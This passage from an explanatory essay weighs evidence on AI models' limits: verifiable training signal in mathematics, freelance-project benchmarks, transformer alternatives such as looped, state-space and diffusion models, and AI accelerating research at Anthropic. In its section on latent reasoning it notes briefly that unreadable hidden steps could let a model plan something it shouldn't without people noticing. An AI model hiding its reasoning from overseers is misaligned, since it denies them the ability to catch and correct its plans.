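An earlier result supports the same conclusion. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, a general reasoning model that did not have to write its proofs in Lean, solved five of the six Olympiad problems. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four in 2024. Formal checking may still have been important in training these models. If so, its benefits last when the models work without a checker, and similar gains in other fields would depend on whether those fields can supply a comparable training signal.

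Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn, who observed that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a corporate tax return. Of these two tasks, the tax return is easier to check. A program can check its arithmetic and whether it follows many of the rules, though not whether a particular dinner was a business expense. A negotiator seldom finds out whether the other side would have accepted a higher price.

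Aaronson objected to a similar complaint in October. He knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results, including its slightly faster method for a calculation called the Fourier transform. But he argued in *The Mathocalypse* that direct practical use is a poor measure of mathematical progress. He had no doubt that if mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 papers, they would find new uses for them, some of them practical. His argument makes human understanding more important, unless people are content to let AI apply the ideas too.

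### Proving and asking questions

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that even perfect automation of proof would leave the most important mathematical work undone (Ord (2026), in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*). Mathematicians also have to decide which questions are worth asking, and they sometimes open new fields. People studied geometry for two thousand years before anyone worked out the geometry of curved spaces, although Ord thinks someone could have explained the main ideas to Euclid in an afternoon.

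Good questions are hard to find because there are so many bad ones. There are more mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal page than particles in the observable universe. A machine that checked one per microsecond would probably not reach an interesting one before the stars burned out. People somehow find promising questions without considering the rest.

Ord also measures this in bits. If a theorem takes 300 bits to write down, the question of whether it is true already contains 299 of them, and the answer adds one. This shows that a question carries information, but it does not measure how hard the question is to answer. Riemann supplied nearly all the bits of his hypothesis in 1859, and the last one took 167 years.

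In August, Ord saw little evidence either way about whether AI could ask good questions. He noted that this skill had no good benchmark, and therefore no good training data or reward to teach it. One chapter of *Grant Sanderson*, Dwarkesh Patel's interview with the creator of the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, covers a related difficulty. Mathematicians may need a century to confirm that some conceptual breakthroughs are valuable, which is too long to wait for a reward during training.

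Patel accepts that AI has progressed most in the parts of mathematics that are easiest to verify, such as finding counterexamples. But he replies to Ord that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions or find new fields. The Riemann proof came a week after Patel wrote this and strengthens his point. Listing the abilities that a system lacks does not by itself show that a given task requires them.

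The Riemann proof may even require more than Patel claimed. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, had told Patel in March that mathematicians value the problem partly because they were fairly sure it needed a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Marcus had heard of no new techniques in the proof, while Alpöge says some of its ideas are new. Neither description is reliable until people understand the 17 million lines. But the proof doesn't weaken Ord's argument, because Riemann asked the question, not Claude.

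Patel thinks the priorities in AI research are the reverse of those in mathematics. A laboratory mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, and it can find out by experiment. Testing many modest ideas there would be far more valuable than proving many minor conjectures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, drew a similar conclusion from the Riemann proof. He expects the methods behind it to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which includes making better AI.

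### Freelance projects

Most paid work has no equivalent of Lean. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the best-known test of such work. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development, audio and data analysis. Half had taken a person more than 11 hours. Each project includes the client's brief, any files the freelancer received, and the finished work.

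An AI agent gets the brief and the files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The score is the share of projects that pass. An agent that designs a good house but leaves out the floor plan gets no partial credit, because a client would not pay for incomplete work.

In October 2025, the best agent passed six of the 240 freelance projects, or 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, so the best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21% in the same announcement. GPT-6 Astra had learned the rules of nearly every hidden game in ARC-AGI-3, but it failed about four in five of the freelance projects.

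In the original study, nearly half of the 2025 agents' rejected projects were of poor quality, with flaws such as crude drawings or robotic voice-overs. About a third were incomplete, and some contained damaged files or files in the wrong format. Others were inconsistent. For example, a building might look different from one view to the next. The agents did best at editing audio, making images, writing reports and collecting data from the web.

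Some of these failures occurred even though the results were easy to check. A simple program can check whether a video file opens and is as long as the client asked. If an agent delivers a damaged file, its developers probably had not trained it to inspect its work before delivering it. Such faults should be among the first to disappear with better training and harnesses. It is harder to write a test for whether an animation has charm or a logo suits a law firm.

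Research inside AI companies falls between proofs and freelance work. According to Patel, Anthropic reported in September that, by its own measure, Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. In November, after three months inside the company, METR's staff concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of this acceleration probably came from using AI.

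These figures are harder to interpret than the freelance scores, because a company decides for itself what counts as leading a piece of work. They still fit Patel's argument, because in a well-scoped research task someone has already defined success, and an experiment often gives a clear result within hours or days.

### Architecture or training signal

Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* points out that answers in mathematics are either right or wrong, and a computer can judge them as often as developers like. If people instead spent ten minutes judging one attempt at each of AlphaProof's 80 million statements, the work would take about 6,700 person-years, at 2,000 hours a year. Judging an architect's drawings or a short film takes longer than ten minutes, and two experts may disagree.

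Developers can use another language model as the judge instead, but the table of imperfect checkers shows that this works poorly when the model being trained rarely succeeds. If the judge accepts one bad design in ten, most of the designs it passes from such a model will be bad, and training will reinforce whatever it wrongly lets through. The same judge works well once the model usually produces good designs.

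Ord's distinction allows a fairer comparison than the one between theorems and logos. Proving a theorem and choosing a question belong to the same field and use the same notation, and the same network can attempt both. If AI turns out to be much better at proving, the lack of a reward for good questions can explain the difference more easily than the subject matter or the architecture can. This is still a prediction, because nobody has a good way to measure the quality of questions.

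The freelance scores are also evidence against a limit built into the architecture, because they rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in little over a year with no sign that the companies had abandoned the transformer. Models may still do worse on some projects because of how the network handles images, sound and space, which would be a fault of design rather than feedback. Other projects may depend on lasting experience with a particular client, which current models lack. The published scores do not distinguish between these causes.

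This evidence suggests that most of the gap comes from how much training feedback is available. Needing so much feedback is still a weakness, as is needing far more text than a person takes in. But it would count as a limit of the transformer only if another design needed much less of the same feedback.

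## Changing or replacing the architecture

Some very small networks have learned from little feedback to solve Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of hard puzzles that require the solver to make guesses and undo them. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network with 27 million weights, trained on 1,000 of these puzzles, solved 55% of new ones. The language models o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved none. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) later reported 87% for a network with 5 million weights.

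These networks succeed mainly because of how often they use their layers. Many other proposed replacements for the transformer also keep much of it but change how often the layers run, what the model stores, the order in which it generates text, or what it learns to predict.

### Running the same layers repeatedly

Jolicoeur-Martineau's network has two layers. It keeps a draft answer for all 81 cells and working notes in the form of vectors. It updates the notes six times and then the draft once, and repeats this three times per cycle, so each cycle runs the puzzle through 42 layers in sequence. Over 16 cycles, the total is 672 layers, or 11 times as many as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. During training, a program compares the draft with the solution after every cycle, so the network learns to improve a flawed draft.

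Wang and colleagues also trained an ordinary transformer of the same size that had to answer in one pass. It solved no puzzles, which is good evidence that the repetition matters.

The comparison with language models is less fair. The small networks trained only on these puzzles and cannot read a sentence. Relabelling the digits and rearranging the rows also turned each training puzzle into many more. Jolicoeur-Martineau's best Sudoku network replaced attention with a layer built for a small fixed grid. That version scored 0% on large mazes, while the version with attention scored 85%. A language model that can run code could solve any puzzle of this kind with a short program that guesses and backtracks.

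Looped language models apply the same idea to text. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights that run their layers up to four times per token. On many benchmarks, these models matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion weights. In controlled experiments, looping made a model better at combining the facts it had stored but did not help it store more. Looping saves memory more than computation, since four passes through 2.6 billion weights take about as much arithmetic as one pass through 10 billion.

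Another way to add steps is to let a model reason without writing tokens. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to take as its next input the vector from which it would otherwise choose a token. That vector has 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits each, whereas a token from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 carries at most 15.6 bits.

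On a logic puzzle that required finding a path through a network of categories, hidden reasoning was 97% accurate, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. The vector used in a hidden step can apparently keep several possible paths open at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one. But on the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, written reasoning was more accurate, at 42.9% compared with 34.1% for hidden reasoning.

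Hidden reasoning also makes training slower. A transformer can process all the steps of a written solution in parallel because their text is already available, but it must compute hidden steps one at a time, since each depends on the one before. And because people can't read the hidden steps, they can't easily find where the reasoning went wrong or notice that a model is planning something it shouldn't.

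### Cheaper memory for long texts

Besides making a quadratic number of comparisons, attention uses a lot of memory on long texts, because the model has to store a key and a value for every earlier token in every layer. If a model has 80 layers with 64 heads each, and each key and each value has 128 two-byte numbers in each head, it stores about 2.6 megabytes per token, or 2.6 terabytes for a million tokens.

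Most changes to attention since 2017 reduce this storage. In multi-query attention, from 2019, all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values, which would cut the example to 41 gigabytes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes this as the step that made long windows practical, though it reduced quality somewhat. Later versions recovered most of that quality, either by storing compressed keys and values or by having small groups of heads share a set. With groups of eight, the example needs 328 gigabytes, close to the 320 that Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* gives for a model with 70 billion weights.

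State-space models such as Mamba, from 2023, avoid the growing store altogether. They keep a state of fixed size and update it with each token by a rule of the form

new state = a × old state + b × input

Mamba uses each token to set how much of its existing memory to keep and how much new information to add, so it can learn to keep an important name and let filler words fade. Each token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, so total computation grows in proportion to length.

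A model with a fixed-size state can't exactly recall every long text. If the state consists of 100,000 numbers of 16 bits, it holds 1.6 million bits. An arbitrary sequence of tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary takes 15.6 bits per token, so beyond about 102,000 tokens some different sequences must lead to the same state, and the model can't repeat all of them correctly. Ordinary text is more predictable than this, but a long list of phone numbers or file names is not. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) found that transformers were much better than state-space models at copying text and looking things up in it. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* places the usual kinds of state-space model in TC0, so they have the same limit on sequential steps as transformers.

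Hybrid models keep some attention layers for recall and replace the others with layers that need less computation. AI21's Jamba has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. According to Dubach, it handles 256,000 tokens of context and produces text three times as fast as Mixtral, a transformer. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has one full attention layer for every three that need less computation.

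When a model replaces only some of its attention layers, the number of comparisons in the remaining ones still grows with the square of the input length, but a model that keeps one attention layer in eight makes only an eighth as many comparisons as one that keeps them all. Whether a model could drop attention completely without losing any ability depends on the tasks.

### Comparing every document with every other

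A design is "truly subquadratic" if its running time grows no faster than n raised to some fixed power below 2, where n is the length of the input. Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, proved that if a well-known conjecture is true, no such design can do certain tasks that a transformer can. These tasks involve finding the most or least similar pair of documents in a collection.

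Each document can be represented as a list of zeros and ones that records which of a set of key words it contains. Two documents that share no key word have a similarity of zero. Finding the least similar pair and checking it therefore also shows whether any two documents share no key word. Determining whether such a pair exists is known as the Orthogonal Vectors problem. The obvious method compares every pair, which takes about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 documents.

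A one-layer transformer with a single attention head can detect whether any two documents in a set share no key words. Alman and Yu choose the model's parameters so that the attention score between two documents is −3 ln n times the number of key words they share, where n is the number of documents. Before softmax divides by the total, a pair that shares no key words has a weight of 1, and any other pair has a weight of at most 1/n³. Alman and Yu also add an empty document, which always has a weight of 1 before the division and contributes nothing to the result.

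Suppose there are 1,000 documents and 20 key words. If some document shares no key word with another, the head's output at that document's position is at least 1/1,001, or about 0.001. If every pair shares a key word, no output exceeds 0.00002. The feed-forward network after the attention head can easily distinguish these two cases.

The claim that nothing faster exists originally rested on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which concerns the problem of deciding whether some assignment of n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ steps. The ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) holds that the time must grow exponentially with n even when each condition involves only three variables. SETH holds that as conditions are allowed to involve more variables, no method stays much faster than trying every assignment.

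Both hypotheses are false. Chukhin (2026) explains in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that OpenAI and Anthropic independently published algorithms in October 2026 that need less than exponential time for any fixed number of variables per condition. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted ETH, told AFP he felt vindicated, while Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed ETH with Ramamohan Paturi, would have preferred a human to disprove it.

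Alman and Yu's result survives because it can be based on a weaker assumption, the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. This conjecture says that for any power below 2, such as n^1.99, there are collections for which no algorithm is that fast, even if the number of key words grows only in proportion to log n. SETH implies the conjecture, but nobody has shown the reverse, so the conjecture could be true even though SETH is false. Chukhin reports that the conjecture remains open and that the new algorithms are not known to speed up Orthogonal Vectors enough to refute it.

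But the conjecture has lost much of its support, since SETH was the main reason to believe it. In November, *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refuted another hypothesis, which theorists had used to argue that a version of Orthogonal Vectors with more key words is hard. Fischer obtained the result almost entirely from AI models. Some new evidence supports the conjecture. Chukhin proved, without relying on unproved assumptions, that AC0 circuits need close to n² gates for Orthogonal Vectors when the lists are somewhat longer than in the conjecture. That proof does not cover circuits with majority gates or computations with many sequential steps.

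SETH is false, so it also can't support the common claim that attention requires quadratic time. Dubach, for example, calls quadratic time a necessary lower bound unless a foundational conjecture, in this case SETH, is wrong. Alman and Yu's construction offers a replacement argument. If one attention head can solve Orthogonal Vectors, and Orthogonal Vectors needs quadratic time, then computing attention exactly does too.

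If the conjecture were also refuted, the practical effect might be small. The algorithm that refuted a similar hypothesis in October, about finding three numbers that sum to zero, takes time proportional to n^1.9992 instead of n². For a million items, the smaller exponent alone reduces the time by about 1%. The theorem also has little effect on subquadratic models today, because it concerns exact answers on the hardest large collections, and a model can pass the comparison to an ordinary program, which checks 50 million pairs quickly.

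### Writing in any order

A diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks. It predicts all the missing tokens at once, keeps those to which it assigns the highest probability, and repeats this until no blanks remain. An ordinary model needs 1,000 passes for 1,000 tokens, while a diffusion model might need 50. Google's Gemini Diffusion produced 1,479 tokens a second, according to Dubach.

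Diffusion changes the order in which a model writes and the task it is trained on, but it needn't change the network. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights. LLaDA is a transformer in which each position can draw on later positions as well as earlier ones. It performed about as well as Llama 3 8B, an ordinary model of the same size.

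LLaDA learns to fill blanks anywhere in a text, including predicting earlier text from later text, which should help with the reversal curse. Nie and colleagues tested this with lines from famous Chinese poems. GPT-4o supplied the next line 83% of the time but the previous line only 34% of the time. LLaDA supplied the next line about half the time and the previous line slightly less often. Its recall was therefore more even across the two directions than GPT-4o's, but not better overall.

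Filling many blanks at once creates errors. If a sentence could name either New York or Los Angeles, a model that fills the two blanks separately might write "New Angeles". Filling fewer blanks per pass avoids this but is slower. In the simplest versions, the model also can't change a token once it has accepted it, so it can't correct its mistakes.

Fewer passes also mean fewer sequential steps. In the five-cups problem, each row depends on the previous one. A model that wrote a thousand rows in 50 passes would have to work out about 20 rows per pass, which would bring back part of the difficulty that written reasoning removed.

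### Predicting a summary instead of the data

LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), changes what the system predicts. Much of what happens in a video is unpredictable and unimportant, such as the exact movement of leaves behind a passing car. A system that predicts every pixel has to predict the leaves too. JEPA instead turns the video into vectors and predicts those, which lets it leave out details that can't be predicted.

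During training, an encoder network turns the visible part of a video into vectors, and a second network uses them to predict the vectors the encoder would produce for a hidden part. If the encoder turned every video into the same vector, the predictions would be perfect but useless. To prevent this, developers take the target vectors from a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which the training signal does not alter directly.

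In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained such a system at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. They then used less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to train a predictor of how an action would change the scene. To move an object, the robot takes a picture of the goal, tests many possible actions in the predictor, carries out the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal, and then plans again. In laboratories that did not appear in its training data, it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80% of attempts.

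The V-JEPA 2 result supports LeCun's claim that watching the world teaches something useful about acting in it, since the robot needed few recordings of its own. It is much weaker evidence about office work or mathematics, because the robot's tasks take seconds and V-JEPA 2 can't explain its actions in words without a language model attached. *Transformer* reports that predicting outcomes before acting still works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

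LeCun's company, AMI Labs, wants to extend the approach to cause and effect in general. In principle, such a system could break a goal, such as entering a new market, into progressively smaller steps and predict the result of each. *Transformer* separates this into two bets, one on learning a model of the world and one on reinforcement learning that uses it. Neither requires replacing the transformer network. V-JEPA 2's encoder and predictor are both transformers, so LeCun's objection applies to training on text and to predicting raw data one piece at a time.

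### How far current models have moved from the 2017 design

Open models have accumulated many modest changes to the Transformer. OLMo-2, from the Allen Institute for AI, encodes position by rotating queries and keys, so that attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. It also uses a different feed-forward layer and rescales its vectors at different points to keep training stable. DeepSeek-V4 goes further, with mixture-of-experts layers, compressed attention and new connections between layers. Qwen3-Next replaces three quarters of the attention layers.

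Much less is public about the strongest models, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their designs. Google described Gemini 2.5 in 2025 as a mixture-of-experts transformer, but that description fits many designs. Dubach cites a survey of the top ten models on each major benchmark, which found that all were transformers. The survey predates the leading models of late 2026, so it can't rule out a larger change that a company has since made in private.

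### More from data than from design

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, tried to measure how much these changes had contributed. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models using every combination of recipe and collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained filter to pick useful pages from a much larger part of the web.

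The study used five computing budgets, the largest being 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and varied model size at each one to find the best balance between weights and training tokens. All models had the same tokens and a window of 2,048. How well they predicted text couldn't be compared because the texts differed, so the study used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

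Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the computation needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

The two kinds of progress seemed largely independent, since a fixed effect for the recipe plus one for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores. But the multipliers don't combine neatly. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, while the measured improvement from changing both was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. The ratio between data and design is therefore less certain than the two multipliers suggest.

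Scale is a larger problem, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took roughly a million times as much computation as the study's largest runs, by the same method of counting. Many changes to the transformer are meant to keep huge training runs stable or make long context windows practical, so a small model with a short window gains nothing from them. Small models also benefit more from careful data filtering, because they have less capacity to spare for poor text. Patel and Han acknowledge both limitations.

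Other evidence supports their main result. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most measured progress in software may come from better data, and much of the rest from a few changes that matter more as models grow. Willison (2024) quoted an OpenAI researcher who had found that nearly all sufficiently large models converge to the same behaviour when trained on the same data for long enough.

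Every recipe in the study used a transformer, so the study measures the gains from refining that design and does not test a replacement for it. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han credit with much of the progress of the past two years.

### AI that looks for better designs

A limit on current models would matter less if those models could design an architecture without it. AI systems already improve parts of their own training. AlphaEvolve found a way to run one component of Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released AutoResearch, a 630-line program that lets a model change training code, run a five-minute experiment, keep what works and repeat. Dubach reports that it found about 20 improvements to code Karpathy had already tuned carefully, which together cut training time by 11%.

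METR (2026) describes a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. By April, AI agents had produced four recent entries in its record. The contest also produced Muon, a method of adjusting weights that the developers of the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 adopted, so such work can matter at full scale. But these advances all improve a known design rather than replace it with a new architecture that removes one of the transformer's limits.

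Patel thinks finding a new architecture may require less originality than people assume. Researchers knew before 2017 that attention could carry information across long texts and make training more parallel. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, the discovery needed persistence and broad knowledge of existing ideas, which are strengths of current models.

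Cindy Wu objected that improving a score first requires a good definition of what to score, which is most of the work. Patel replied that AI research has several measures that would apply to any design, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters a new video game. This reply is convincing for text prediction, which is quick to measure, but less so for the ability to learn a job over months, because each test of a new design would itself take months.

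The best evidence that AI already speeds up this research is METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR had access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including the scores of unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the speed of progress between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the figure was 1.9.

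METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that new staff, new data or a single breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. The result surprised some specialists. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

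Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The index also covers tasks that are easy to score, so it may overstate general progress. Infobae reports that METR is also concerned that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

People also still direct the work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that researchers mainly used the models as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. According to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Designing a successor to the transformer would presumably be one of those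 contributions.

Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, expects a longer wait. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he argued that AI research depends on experiments as well as ideas, and that more researchers, human or artificial, can't replace the computing power that experiments need. Research effort and computing power have grown together, so past progress doesn't show how much effort alone would achieve. He also thinks that models still lack several abilities that people find easy, and that each may take much more computation, as earlier ones did.

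If half of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments, even instant thinking and coding can only double its speed. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If 55% of the work went 12 times as fast and the rest stayed at the same speed, the total would be about twice as fast, which is what METR found for the company. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, so the match may be a coincidence.

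METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress within the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion. This is evidence against Erdil's view in the short run. Epoch AI's point about scale supports his view, at least for new architectures. If the best changes show their value only in large models, five-minute experiments won't find them, and each serious candidate will need an expensive training run.

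Improving training data may be easier to automate than improving architectures. Greenblatt observed that many past improvements in training data are the kind that automated researchers could find by filtering the text in different ways, training a model on each version and comparing the results. If data remains the main source of progress, AI research could speed up considerably without anyone replacing the transformer.
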